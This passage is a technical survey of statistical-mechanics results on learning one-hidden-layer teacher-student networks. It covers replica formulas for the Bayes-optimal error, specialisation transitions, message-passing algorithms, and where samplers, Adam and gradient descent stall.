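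The teacher's output splits in the same way. Its linear part depends on the $d$ entries of the vector $W^\top a$, and its quadratic part depends on the roughly $d^2/2$ distinct entries of the matrix $S=W^\top\mathrm{diag}(a)W/\sqrt k$. The cubic part has about $d^3/6$ coefficients. A number of samples proportional to $d^2$ therefore determines the linear part completely and the quadratic part partly, but is far too small to estimate the cubic coefficients separately. The student can learn them only through the $kd$ hidden weights, which determine all the coefficients at once. Until the student's units align with the teacher's, the cubic and higher parts act as extra label noise.

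The overlaps between units lead to the same conclusion. If the inputs of a teacher unit and a student unit have correlation $\omega$, their outputs have covariance $\sum_\ell c_\ell\,\omega^\ell$. Without specialisation, all these correlations are of order $1/\sqrt d$, and the cubic terms vanish from the covariance of the two networks' outputs, as in the linear sample regime. The quadratic terms can add up to order $k/d$, which stays constant as the network grows. The student can therefore reproduce the quadratic part through many small overlaps, but it needs large overlaps between individual units to reproduce the cubic part.

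### Two overlaps determine the error

The theory needs two quantities, which physicists call order parameters. Both compare the teacher with a posterior draw:

- $R=\mathrm{Tr}(S_0S)/d^2$ measures how well the draw's matrix $S$ matches the teacher's matrix $S_0$.
- $Q(a)$ is the average of $w^0_i\cdot w_i/d$ over the hidden units with readout weight $a$, after relabelling the student's units to match the teacher's. It is 0 without specialisation and 1 when the student knows these units exactly.

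With $\bar a$ the mean readout weight and $g(x)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}c_\ell x^\ell$, define

$$K_d=c_1+c_2(1+\gamma\bar a^2)+g(1),\qquad K=c_1+c_2R+\mathbb E_a\big[a^2g(Q(a))\big].$$

$K_d$ is the variance of the teacher's output, and $K$ is the covariance between the outputs of two posterior draws. The Bayes-optimal excess error is

$$\varepsilon=K_d-K .$$

The student learns the linear part perfectly, so it appears in both and cancels. The term with $\gamma\bar a^2$ comes from a function of the input's length alone, which a learner can estimate from very little data.

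The formula assumes that the outputs of several posterior draws at the same new input are jointly Gaussian, as Cui and colleagues assumed in the linear sample regime. Barbier and colleagues tested this assumption on a ReLU network with $d=300$, $k=150$ and $\alpha_2=3$. They used moment-generating functions to compare the joint distribution of the teacher's and a sampled student's outputs with the predicted Gaussian, and found an average relative difference of 1.5%.

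### The variational formula

The replica method gives $R$ and $Q(a)$ as the values that maximise the free entropy, which is the average logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant per sample. The free entropy consists of three main contributions:

- The label term equals $-\tfrac12\ln(\Delta+\varepsilon)$ up to a constant, so it grows as the predictions become more accurate.
- The weight term falls as $Q(a)$ rises, because few weight configurations have a large overlap with the teacher. It comes from the problem of estimating a single weight from a noisy observation of it. The full shape of the weight prior enters the formula only here.
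- The matrix term does the same for $R$, and comes from the problem of denoising $S$. Aligned units already reveal part of $S$, so this term counts only the information about $S$ that goes beyond what $Q(a)$ implies.

In practice, one iterates the stationary-point equations from two kinds of starting values. Starting from zero overlap leads to the non-specialised solution, and starting from overlaps close to 1 leads to a specialised one if it exists. The solution with the larger free entropy gives the limit. The other is metastable, meaning a sampler can stay near it for a long time even though it carries a negligible share of the posterior probability.

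For odd activations, $c_2=0$ and the matrix term drops out. With Gaussian hidden weights, the weight term also has a closed form, and the task is to maximise

$$-\frac{\alpha_2}{\gamma}\ln(\Delta+\varepsilon)+\mathbb E_a\big[Q(a)+\ln(1-Q(a))\big],\qquad \varepsilon=g(1)-\mathbb E_a\big[a^2g(Q(a))\big].$$

For erf units, $g(x)=\frac2\pi(\arcsin(sx)-sx)$ with $s=2/3$. For other odd activations, a few numerically computed Hermite coefficients are enough to compute $g$. The next table gives the result for $\tanh(2z)$ with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.1$.

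| $\alpha_2$ | Samples per hidden weight | Limit, all readouts 1 | Limit, Gaussian readouts | Best kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.103 | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.103 | 0.052 | 0.103 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.103 |

With equal readouts, extra data make no difference until $\alpha_2\approx1.76$, where the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.83 and the error drops from 0.103 to 0.055. With much more data, the error approaches $\Delta kd/n$, the usual value for a regression with $kd$ unknowns. As the label noise goes to zero, the jump moves to $n=kd$, or one sample per hidden weight, and the error is zero beyond it.

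### The universal phase and the specialisation phase

Below the first jump, $Q(a)=0$ for all readouts and the weight term vanishes. The limit then depends on the prior of the hidden weights only through its mean and variance, so Barbier and colleagues call this range the universal phase. A teacher with hidden weights of $\pm1$ is therefore exactly as hard to learn as one with Gaussian weights. The student learns to match the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, but no student unit resembles a teacher unit.

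How much this achieves depends on the activation. For $\tanh(2z)$, the student learns only the linear part, and its error stays at the $\alpha\to\infty$ limit of the linear sample regime. For ReLU, 88% of the nonlinear variance is quadratic, so the error falls steadily even without specialisation. When the readouts have mean zero, the formula for a very wide quadratic teacher gives an upper bound on the excess error, using a signal of $c_2$, a residual error of $\Delta+g(1)$ and $2\alpha_2$ samples per unknown. With $\Delta=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=2.5$, the bound is 0.031. Without specialisation, the error cannot fall below 0.011, the variance of the higher degrees, at any sample size proportional to $d^2$.

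In the specialisation phase, individual units align and the full shape of the weight prior matters, as the quadratic activation shows. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* explains that the rotations of Gaussian hidden units have entropy of order $d^2$, as large as the information in the data, so a small hint about the units could not single out one rotation. If the weights are $\pm1$, almost all rotations would produce values other than $\pm1$. Only reorderings and sign flips of the units remain, and their entropy is negligible. The theory therefore predicts specialisation for binary weights even with a purely quadratic activation. For Gaussian weights, specialisation requires an activation with a part of degree three or higher.

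### Why strong readouts come first

A hidden unit with readout $a$ contributes to the variance of the labels in proportion to $a^2$, while the noise is the same for all units. Units with large readouts therefore have a higher signal-to-noise ratio and align at smaller $\alpha_2$.

Barbier and colleagues demonstrate this with readouts that take the values $\pm3/\sqrt5$ and $\pm1/\sqrt5$ equally often. For $\tanh(2z)$ with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the units whose readouts are larger in magnitude align near $\alpha_2=1$, and the rest only near $\alpha_2=5$. The second transition barely changes the error, because the units with smaller readouts account for a tenth of the readouts' total variance and so for about 0.01 of the error.

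A continuous distribution of readouts produces a continuous sequence of transitions. Nguyen and Barbier give a formula for the start of the sequence. If $a_{\max}$ is the largest readout, the first units align at

$$\alpha_2=\frac{\lambda\,\gamma\,(\Delta+g(1))}{a_{\max}^2},\qquad \lambda=\min_{0<q<1}\frac{-q-\ln(1-q)}{g(q)},$$

where $\lambda$ is about 19.3 for $\tanh(2z)$. Gaussian readouts have no largest value, so in the limit of large sizes a few units align at any $\alpha_2>0$. This is why the Gaussian column in the table improves from the first row. The formula is slightly too pessimistic when many units share the largest readout. With equal readouts it gives 1.96 instead of 1.76, because units that align together reduce each other's noise.

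### Fixed and learned readouts

The limit is the same whether the learner knows the $k$ readouts or has to infer them. One reason is that there are few of them. Another is that the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so only the distribution of the readouts matters. If a student's readouts are drawn from the right distribution and frozen before training, they have nearly the same values as the teacher's, in a different order. In experiments by Barbier and colleagues, sampling the posterior gave the same errors with frozen readouts as with free ones.

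Nguyen and Barbier found that Adam performs worse when the student's readouts are fixed to the teacher's values, because training gets stuck in local minima more often. Free readouts still end up close to the teacher's, but letting them change during training helps the student escape these minima. A comparison of trained networks with the limit can therefore use the limit for either fixed or free readouts, but it should state which the training used.

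### How firmly the formula is established

The formula has no complete proof. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that it is exact for activations without a quadratic part and give a partial proof for a special case. Nguyen and Barbier arrived at the same equations without replicas, by isolating one hidden unit at a time and treating the uncertainty about all the others as Gaussian noise. This argument is also heuristic, but an error in the algebra is unlikely because two different methods agree.

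When the activation has a quadratic part, the replica derivation replaces the true distribution of the matrices $S$ with a simpler one that has matching second moments, and nobody knows whether this changes the result. Barbier and colleagues first wrote that they did not expect their formulas to be exact, and now leave the question open. The quadratic activation with Gaussian weights is a strict test, because Xu and colleagues proved the correct answer for it. For $\gamma$ below about 1, the numerical solution of the general formula wrongly shows specialised units, although its free entropy is within 1% of the correct value. Barbier and colleagues suspect that numerical error may be the cause, because the free entropy hardly changes with $Q$ in this case. Setting $Q=0$ by hand recovers the proven limit.

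### Samplers started at the teacher

Barbier and colleagues tested whether the specialised solution exists by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) from an informed start, with the student's weights equal to the teacher's. They used $d=200$, $k=100$ and $\Delta=0.1$, ReLU and $\tanh(2z)$ activations, and equal, four-valued and Gaussian readouts. Half the error of a single draw, averaged over 12 teachers and training sets, closely matched the specialised solution's error in all cases. The measured overlaps also agreed with $Q(a)$, including how it depends on the readout.

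With little data, the sampler's state eventually stops depending on where it started. For ReLU with equal readouts and $\alpha_2=1$, the sampled units lost their alignment with the teacher's, while the overlap $R$ settled at its predicted value. This directly supports the existence of the universal phase. An informed start gives less precise evidence about where the transition occurs, because a sampler can also stay near the teacher where the specialised solution is only metastable. The exact position of the jump is determined by comparing free entropies.

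For hidden weights of $\pm1$ and polynomial activations of degrees two and three, they used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects them. From informed starts, the errors again matched the theory in both phases.

The inputs need not be Gaussian. One experiment used images of handwritten digits (MNIST), reduced to 12 by 12 pixels, and labelled them with the outputs of a random $\tanh(2z)$ teacher. With $d=144$, the 60,000 training images allow $\alpha_2$ up to about 2.9. The errors matched the theory for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance except at small $\alpha_2$, where a few unusually strong directions in the images probably cause the difference. For correlated inputs, the theory covers only activations without a quadratic part.

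### Random features and GAMP-RIE

Methods that do not recover hidden units should stay at or above the non-specialised error. Barbier and colleagues tested this with random features at $d=150$ and $k=75$. Their student had $3kd=33{,}750$ frozen hidden units, about three times the teacher's 11,325 weights, and a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation. Its error was well above that of the specialised Bayesian network for both ReLU and $\tanh(2z)$. More features would not close this gap, since even an infinitely wide kernel learns only the linear and quadratic parts from $\alpha_2d^2$ samples.

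They also extended GAMP-RIE, the message-passing algorithm for quadratic networks, to general activations. The extended version estimates the linear part and the matrix $S$ and treats the higher-degree terms as noise, so it cannot specialise. Its error follows the non-specialised solution at every $\alpha_2$, including values where the Bayes-optimal error is much lower.

The paper is inconsistent about how GAMP-RIE compares with kernels. It describes the non-specialised network as equal to the best kernel in one place and as better in another. For odd activations, GAMP-RIE and the best kernel must perform equally well, since only the linear part is learnable. When the activation has a quadratic part, GAMP-RIE can do better than a kernel because it also uses the known distribution of the eigenvalues of $S$, but the advantage may be too small to see in a plot.

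### Samplers started at random

An informed start is impossible in practice. From random weights, HMC quickly reaches the non-specialised error and then stops improving for a long time. Barbier and colleagues show this for $\tanh(2z)$ with equal readouts at $\alpha_2=2.5$, where the formula gives an error of 0.103 for the plateau and 0.029 for the limit. For small $d$ the sampler eventually leaves the plateau and its error falls towards the limit, but the time this takes grows exponentially with $d$. They observed the same for ReLU with four-valued readouts at $\alpha_2=3$.

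This explains why training can look more successful in smaller experiments. At $d=150$, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* reports that randomly started HMC reached the specialised solution for $\tanh(2z)$ with equal readouts, but not for ReLU. For binary hidden weights, randomly started Metropolis–Hastings never found the specialised solution in the paper's runs and sometimes ended with a higher error than GAMP-RIE.

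The formula for odd activations shows why leaving the plateau is hard. When the overlap $Q$ is small, the label term rises in proportion to $Q^3$, while the weight term falls by $Q^2/2$. For any $\alpha_2$, the fall is larger than the rise when $Q is small enough, so the non-specialised solution remains a local maximum of the free entropy and a sampler with nearly zero overlap drifts back towards zero. To leave the plateau, the sampler has to cross a barrier to a large overlap. Such crossings become very rare as the network grows, because the free entropy is multiplied by a number of samples proportional to $d^2$.

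### Where Adam stalls

Barbier and colleagues used Adam to train students of the teacher's width from random initial weights. They trained the readouts too, used no weight decay, and set the initial learning rate to 0.01 and the batch size to a quarter of the data. The teachers had equal readouts, $\gamma=0.5$ and almost noiseless labels ($\Delta=0.0001$). At $\alpha_2=5$, there were ten samples per hidden weight.

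For $\tanh(2z)$, the error fell quickly to about the non-specialised value of 0.103 and stayed there. This is some ten thousand times the Bayes limit of about 0.00001. For ReLU, the error plateaued at twice the non-specialised value. In both cases, the number of updates needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with $d$. Adding weight decay did not qualitatively change these results.

The ReLU plateau matches the error expected from a single posterior draw in the metastable state, and randomly started HMC has the same error when it predicts with one draw. Maillard and colleagues found the same factor of two for gradient descent on noiseless quadratic networks. For $\tanh(2z)$, Adam does better than a single draw. Barbier and colleagues attribute this to the missing quadratic part, which leaves only a linear function to learn, and a single optimised model can learn that as well as the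 posterior average does. A tanh student can also become almost linear by shrinking its hidden weights and enlarging its readouts, whereas rescaling a ReLU unit does not change its shape. This may be why only the tanh student removes the random nonlinear part found in a posterior draw.

With ReLU, wider students avoid the factor of two in the error, but their training still plateaus. One experiment used $d=200$, a teacher with 100 hidden units, equal readouts, $\alpha_2=4$ and $\Delta=0.03$. A student with 500 hidden units reached 1.2 times the non-specialised error, as predicted for an average of five posterior draws. Apparently the wide student contains about five networks of the teacher's size, and the readout averages their predictions. Students of all the widths tested failed to approach the specialised error in the available time.

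The evidence for a statistical-computational gap is therefore strong for equal and other discrete readouts, but it is only numerical. It comes from a few algorithms tested at input dimensions of a few hundred at most, so it does not rule out a better algorithm. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can get below the non-specialised error for such teachers.

### Where Adam gets past the plateau

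Training can escape when the network is small. In 2023, Cui and colleagues trained networks with Adam at $d=30$ and $k=20$, where the teacher has only 600 hidden weights. With quadratically many samples, the test error came close to zero, while ridge and kernel regression remained worse. This is consistent with the later results, because an escape time that grows exponentially with $d$ can still be short at $d=30$. Success at this size is therefore little evidence that training would succeed at $d=200$.

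The distribution of the readouts also matters. With Gaussian readouts and much data, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* found that half of Adam's error was consistently below the non-specialised error at $d=150$. This comparison favours Adam because the paper uses the training step with the lowest test error and halves that error to compare it with the limit, although a user of the trained network gets the full error. The paper found no clear sign that training takes exponential time with Gaussian readouts, but it describes its tests as inconclusive.

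A plausible reason for the difference is that the strongest units have a high signal-to-noise ratio and are easy to find. Once the student has learned them, there is less noise when it learns the rest. With equal readouts, no unit has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the others.

### Power-law readouts and the effective width

Nguyen and Barbier studied teachers in which the output weight of hidden unit $i$, $b_i=a_i/\sqrt k$, decays as a power law, with $b_i$ proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ and $\sum_ib_i^2=1$. The activation has no quadratic part, and $n$ can be of any order much larger than $d$.

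Suppose the learner subtracts its best estimate of all units except unit $i$ from the labels. What remains is $b_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x/\sqrt d)$ plus noise. The variance of this noise is about $\Delta+\varepsilon$, the label noise plus the remaining uncertainty about the other units. The learner can recover the unit if

$$\frac nd\,\frac{b_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}>\lambda ,$$

with the same threshold $\lambda$ as before. Below the threshold the unit's overlap is zero, and above it the overlap immediately takes a large value. As $n$ increases, the units cross the threshold in order of strength, and the learning curve descends in steps.

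The effective width $k_c$ is the number of units above the threshold. Each of them contributes an error of order $d/n$, since the learner estimates its $d$ weights from $n$ samples. A unit below the threshold contributes its full variance, which is of order $b_i^2$. For $\beta>1/2$, the sum of the second kind is at most comparable with the sum of the first, so

$$\varepsilon\sim\frac{k_c\,d}{n} .$$

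While some units are still below the threshold, setting $b_i^2$ to a multiple of $d/n$ gives $k_c\sim(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$. For fixed $d$ and $k$, the Bayes-optimal error then falls as $n^{1/(2\beta)-1}$. Once $n$ is well above $k^{2\beta}d$, all units are learnable, so $k_c=k$ and the error falls as $n^{-1}$. For $\beta=1$, the exponent changes from $-1/2$ to $-1$. The error falls more slowly at first because additional data go partly into finding new units instead of improving the estimates of known ones.

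For $\tanh(2z)$ with $\beta=1$, $d=200$, $k=100$ and $\Delta=0.01$, solving the equations at $n=40{,}000$, or two samples per hidden weight, gives an effective width of about 21 and an excess error of about 0.004. The weakest unit becomes learnable only at about 650,000 samples, or 33 per hidden weight, although counting parameters would suggest that two per weight is enough for all 100 units.

These results are also heuristic. HMC simulations at $d=200$ agreed with the predicted overlaps and errors, but they started with the first $k_c$ units equal to the teacher's and the rest random. They therefore confirm the properties of the predicted solution but do not test the value of $k_c$.

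### Adam with power-law readouts

Nguyen and Barbier used Adam to train students of different widths on the teacher in the last example. They trained for 10,000 epochs, with three batches per epoch and a learning rate of 0.003, and rescaled each hidden unit's weight vector to a fixed length after every epoch. They averaged the results over nine runs.

At two samples per hidden weight, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. As the student's width $k_s$ grew, the error first fell as $k_s^{1-2\beta}$, because each extra unit let the student learn another teacher unit. Beyond a critical width, the error rose again. The effective width explains this rise. The learner cannot distinguish teacher units below the threshold from label noise, so additional student units can only fit noise. The Bayes-optimal predictor avoids this problem because averaging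 over the posterior cancels whatever the data do not determine.

Students with a width near $k_c$, or with the best width from a search over ten values, followed both predicted power laws closely, with errors somewhat above the Bayes limit. At the largest sample sizes, the weakest 5% or so of the units remained unlearned, and the error fell more slowly than $n^{-1}$. Nguyen and Barbier cannot tell whether this comes from a computational barrier or from their training settings. They conjecture that Adam learns each unit as an optimal learner would but needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio. If Adam's signal-to-noise threshold is higher than the optimal learner's by a constant factor, the exponents stay the same and only the prefactor of the error increases.

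The threshold condition explains why power-law readouts behave differently from equal ones. When $n=\alpha_2d^2$, the signal-to-noise ratio of unit $i$ is $\alpha_2\,d\,b_i^2/(\Delta+\varepsilon)$. With equal readouts, $b_i^2=1/k$, so the ratio stays constant as the network grows, and all units can remain in the range where recovery is possible but hard. With a power law of exponent $\beta>1/2$, the strongest units have a fixed $b_i^2$, so their ratio grows in proportion to $d$ and ends up far above any constant threshold, including a higher one for Adam. Only units near the edge of the effective width remain hard to recover.

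## A hidden layer of fixed size: the limit, message passing and gradient descent

When the number of hidden units $k$ stays constant while $n$ and $d$ grow together, a number of samples proportional to $d$ is enough to learn the whole hidden layer. The comparison between teacher and student reduces to a matrix with $k^2$ entries. Aubin and colleagues used this to prove a formula for the Bayes limit and work out when an efficient algorithm reaches it. Gradient descent often needs several times as many samples as the best algorithms, and it can get stuck even with unlimited data.

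### The committee machine

In a committee machine, each hidden unit votes $+1$ or $-1$ and the majority decides the label:

$$y=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^k\mathrm{sign}(w_i\cdot x)\Big).$$

All readout weights equal 1, the learner knows this, and the labels are noiseless. The task is classification, but Aubin and colleagues measure squared error. If every label is $\pm1$, a wrong prediction has a squared error of 4. A single posterior draw that is wrong with probability $p$ therefore has a mean squared error of $4p$, and the posterior mean has half of that, $2p$. The published curves show half the posterior mean's error, so they give $p$, the misclassification rate of one posterior draw.

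### A formula with two small problems inside

The overlap matrix $q$ has entries $q_{ij}=w_i^0\cdot w_j/d$, where $w_i^0$ is a teacher unit's weight vector and $w_j$ a student unit's. With hidden weights of variance 1, $q$ is zero when the learner knows nothing and the identity matrix when it knows every unit. Two inference problems with only $k$ unknowns each determine its value:

- **Weights.** Take the $k$ weights that connect one input coordinate to the hidden units. The learner observes $r^{1/2}w$ plus standard Gaussian noise, where the $k\times k$ matrix $r$ sets the precision.
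- **Labels.** Take one new example. Its $k$ hidden inputs are $q^{1/2}V+(I-q)^{1/2}U$, where $V$ and $U$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors. The learner knows $V$, sees the label and has to infer $U$.

Let $\psi(r)$ and $\Psi(q)$ be the average logarithms of the two posteriors' normalising constants. For the full network, the same quantity divided by $d$ tends to

$$\sup_r\,\inf_q\Big\{\psi(r)+\alpha\,\Psi(q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(rq)\Big\},$$

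and the matrix $q$ at the optimum gives the Bayes-optimal error. Setting the derivatives to zero yields

$$q=2\nabla\psi(r),\qquad r=2\alpha\nabla\Psi(q).$$

Better knowledge of the weights makes each label more informative, and more informative labels improve the knowledge of the weights.

The proof connects the network to the two small problems along a continuous path, as in the later proof by Xu and colleagues for the quadratic activation. It has to show that the overlap matrix stays close to its average along the whole path, and this step relies on the unproved technical assumption. The theorem itself assumes bounded weights, a smooth bounded output and a little Gaussian noise. Approximation arguments extend it to Gaussian weights and sign units, and to noiseless labels if the labels are discrete.

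### How AMP follows the same equations

For this model, AMP keeps an estimate of the $k$ weights at each input coordinate. In each round, it uses these estimates to predict the hidden inputs of each training example and computes how the observed label shifts the prediction. It then pools the shifts across examples into one noisy observation of the weights at each coordinate and combines it with the prior. As in GAMP-RIE, a correction removes each example's own earlier influence.

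At large $d$, the overlap between AMP's estimate and the teacher evolves exactly as $q$ does when one repeatedly inserts it into the equation for $r$ and inserts the resulting $r$ into the equation for $q$. AMP therefore ends at a solution of the equations for the Bayes limit. If there are several solutions, it may not reach the one with the largest free entropy.

Researchers conjecture that AMP is the best polynomial-time algorithm for these models. If the conjecture is right, AMP's failures mark a statistical-computational gap.

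### The sample ratios

With few samples, even the optimal learner cannot tell two hidden units apart. All four entries of $q$ are then equal, and the estimates of the two weight vectors coincide. At the specialisation transition, the diagonal entries of $q$ begin to differ from the off-diagonal ones, and the error starts to fall quickly. Networks with a single hidden unit or with linear activations have no such transition.

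| Teacher | Optimal learner | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, Gaussian weights | Specialises at $n=2.04\,d$ | Specialises at $n=2.04\,d$ |
| Two units, weights of $\pm1$ | Predicts perfectly from $n=1.54\,d$ | Specialises at $n=1.58\,d$, predicts perfectly from $n=1.99\,d$ |
| Many units, Gaussian weights | Specialises at $n=7.65\,kd$ | Needs $n$ of order $k^2d$ or more |

For two units with Gaussian weights the transition is gradual, and AMP is optimal throughout. Aubin and colleagues confirmed the predictions for two units by running AMP on ten problems with $d=10{,}000$, and it converged every time.

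With two hidden units, weights of $\pm1$ make perfect prediction possible because the learner only has to identify $2d$ signs. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with probability $1/4$ each and 0 when the units' outputs cancel, so it carries at most 1.5 bits. Identifying the signs therefore takes at least about $1.33\,d$ samples, and the optimal learner needs $1.54\,d$. Between $1.54\,d$ and $1.99\,d$, the data determine the teacher but AMP does not find it.

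The third row covers the limit of large $k$, taken after $d$ has gone to infinity. A specialised solution first appears at $7.17$ samples per hidden weight and becomes optimal at $7.65$. Until then, the learner recovers only the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, and a single draw from the posterior misclassifies about 28% of new examples. The best classifier that uses only this sum takes the sign of the teacher's linear part and has an error rate of $\arccos(\sqrt{2/\pi})/\pi$, or about 21%.

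After the jump, the misclassification rate of a posterior draw eventually falls as $1.25\,kd/n$. AMP stays on the plateau because the non-specialised solution remains stable at any fixed number of samples per hidden weight. For a large committee, the optimal learner therefore has a low error over a wide range of sample sizes where AMP does not.

### Many hidden units, but far fewer than inputs

*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* extends the theory to general activations and to ordinary training. It takes $d$ to infinity first, then $k$, and measures the amount of data by $\bar\alpha=n/(kd)$, the number of samples per hidden weight. The student has the teacher's readout weights, which all equal 1 in the examples, and learns only the hidden layer.

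A single replica calculation covers both Bayesian prediction and training. It describes hidden weights drawn with probability density proportional to $e^{-\beta L(W)}$, where

$$L(W)=\tfrac12\sum_{\mu=1}^n\big(y_\mu-f_W(x_\mu)\big)^2+\tfrac\lambda2\|W\|^2 .$$

This density is the Bayesian posterior when $\beta=1/\Delta$, the weight decay is $\lambda=\Delta$, and $\Delta_1=1$. As $\beta$ grows, draws from it concentrate on the minima of the training loss, which an optimiser is meant to find.

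For activations without a quadratic part, the Bayes limit matches the formula of Barbier and colleagues for $k$ proportional to $d$, at the same $\bar\alpha$. The earlier threshold for $\tanh(2z)$ with equal readouts, about 3.5 samples per hidden weight, therefore also applies to narrow networks. If the activation has a quadratic part, the two theories agree only when $k/d$ is small, and $k=d/50$ was small enough in the example tested.

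### The best weight decay

A trained student can end up in one of three states. In the symmetric state, its hidden units are equally related to all teacher units. In the specialised state, they align with individual teacher units. In the memorisation state, students trained on the same data from different starting points learn similar hidden units that do not resemble the teacher's, and they generalise poorly.

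The best weight decay depends on which of these states the student can reach. For erf units with $k=10$ and almost noiseless labels ($\Delta=0.0001$), the theory predicts that a strong penalty is best below the sample size at which the Bayes-optimal learner specialises, because it prevents memorisation and keeps the student in the symmetric state, which is optimal when data are scarce. Above that sample size, the penalty must be much weaker so that the units can align with the teacher's, but not so weak that memorisation returns. The best value is close to the boundary where the memorisation state stops being the most probable one.

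Tuning the penalty in this way at each sample size brings the error close to the Bayes limit, but no single penalty does so at all sample sizes. The tuning compensates for not averaging over the posterior, an average that uses $\lambda=\Delta$ at every sample size.

These errors belong to the most probable state at each penalty. Training that starts from random weights may not find that state.

### Gradient descent and long Langevin runs

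Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added random noise. After running long enough, it samples weights with density proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, so comparing it with gradient descent tests whether gradient descent ends at typical minima of the loss. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* makes this comparison for noiseless ReLU and erf teachers with $k=10$, $d=500$ and $\lambda=0.01$.

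From random initial weights, one run of gradient descent had about the same test error as the average over 500 Langevin samples at $\beta=10{,}000$, although gradient descent adds no noise and does not explore other solutions. A gradient descent run took at most 16 hours and a Langevin run up to 58. The comparison used one dataset per setting.

Both methods also failed just above the transition, where the specialised state is the most probable one but neither method reached it from random starts. Gradient descent found it only with at least about 2.3 samples per hidden weight for ReLU and 2.5 for erf. Without noise, the Bayes-optimal error is zero once there is at least one sample per hidden weight, so gradient descent needed more than twice as much data as the optimal learner.

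Langevin runs with informed starts stayed in the specialised state at sample sizes where runs with random starts did not reach it. Slow dynamics cause this failure, as they do for wider hidden layers.

Informed starts can also give misleadingly low errors. At small $\bar\alpha$, some of these runs had errors below the Bayes limit, which no method can beat on average from the data alone. The starting weights contained information about the teacher, and the runs were too short to erase it.

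### Easy and hard directions

The Langevin experiments locate the failure for one network size. For constant $k$, *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) derives a threshold that predicts how many samples gradient descent needs. The targets depend on the input only through $k$ weighted sums, as does the output of a teacher with $k$ hidden units. Full-batch gradient descent trains the hidden weights of a student with $k_s$ hidden units and fixed readouts.

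Some of the target's directions are easy to learn and others are hard. In a teacher with two hidden units and equal readouts, exchanging the units leaves every label unchanged. As a result, given the label and the input's component along the sum of the weight vectors, $w_1+w_2$, the average component along the difference, $w_1-w_2$, is zero. This makes the difference much harder to learn from the labels than the sum. A student has to learn this hard direction to specialise, because without it the two units look the same.

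Dandi and co-workers proved that gradient descent learns the easy directions in a constant number of steps if the student is wide enough. Montanari and Wang proved that it learns nothing about the hard directions in any constant number of steps. After this first phase, the student's hidden weights have a component of only order $1/\sqrt d$ along the hard directions. Whether that component grows depends on the curvature of the loss.

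### The Hessian threshold

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward along the corresponding eigenvector, so even a tiny component in that direction grows exponentially during training. In a wide student, the part of the Hessian with the most negative eigenvalues splits, to a good approximation, into one $d\times d$ block per hidden unit. Up to that unit's readout weight, the block for unit $j$ is

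$$H_j=\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^n \ell'_\mu\;\tilde\sigma''(w_j\cdot x_\mu+b_j)\;x_\mu x_\mu^\top ,$$

where $\ell'_\mu$ is the derivative of the loss on example $\mu$ with respect to the network's output, and $b_j$ is the unit's bias.

This is an average of the matrices $x_\mu x_\mu^\top$ with weights that depend on the labels. If $n/d$ is small, sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues over a broad band, and no eigenvector contains information about the hard directions. Above a critical ratio, a negative eigenvalue separates from the band, and its eigenvector has a fixed overlap with the hard directions. Gradient descent can then lower the loss by moving along this eigenvector, which takes on the order of $\ln d$ steps, as in one-pass training.

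Montanari and Wang computed the critical ratio for the noiseless target $y=z^2$, where $z$ is the input's component along one unknown direction. They used a single hidden unit as the student and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

| Method | Samples needed, $n/d$ |
|---|---|
| Best known efficient algorithm | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent, activation $9(1-e^{-z^2/9})$ | about 3.6 |
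| Gradient descent, GeLU (a smooth version of ReLU) | about 6.0 |

These ratios are for finding the direction with better-than-chance accuracy. No method can do this below 0.5, so the efficient algorithm does as well here as one with unlimited computation. In 60 runs per setting at $d=1000$ to $4000$, gradient descent began to succeed close to the predicted values. Starting GeLU training from the estimate of an optimal spectral method, which computes an eigenvector of a weighted data matrix, reduced the number of samples needed about fivefold.

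Gradient descent falls short because it amounts to a spectral method that weights the examples poorly. The best spectral method uses the weighting that reveals the direction most clearly. In gradient descent, the loss, the activation and the training so far determine the weighting, and early training makes it worse. For GeLU, the critical ratio rises from about 4.35 at initialisation to 5.85 after ten steps. A plausible reason is that the student has by then fitted part of the training labels, which leaves less information in the remaining errors.

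The results about the Hessian are proved for any constant number of steps. Simulations support the hypothesis that the same threshold determines the outcome of longer training.

The threshold also accounts for "grokking", a sudden drop in test error long after the training error has fallen. In runs with GeLU at $d=5000$, the student at first fitted the training data without learning the direction. It never learned the direction with $n=5d$, but learned it after about 300 steps with $n=10d$, after about 100 with $n=15d$, and with hardly any delay with $n=50d$.

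### Layer-wise training with close to $d$ samples

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a different training scheme reaches a low test error with little more than $d$ samples. The scheme trains the hidden layer first, from very small initial weights, and then fits the readout on fresh data. The targets are polynomials in a constant number of directions.

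At the start, the network's output is almost zero and the activation is approximately quadratic. Each gradient step then multiplies every hidden unit's weight vector by nearly the same matrix,

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^n\ell'(0,y_\mu)\,x_\mu x_\mu^\top ,$$

where $\ell'(0,y)$ is the derivative of the loss at zero output. Repeated multiplication amplifies the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which are the target's directions if there are enough samples.

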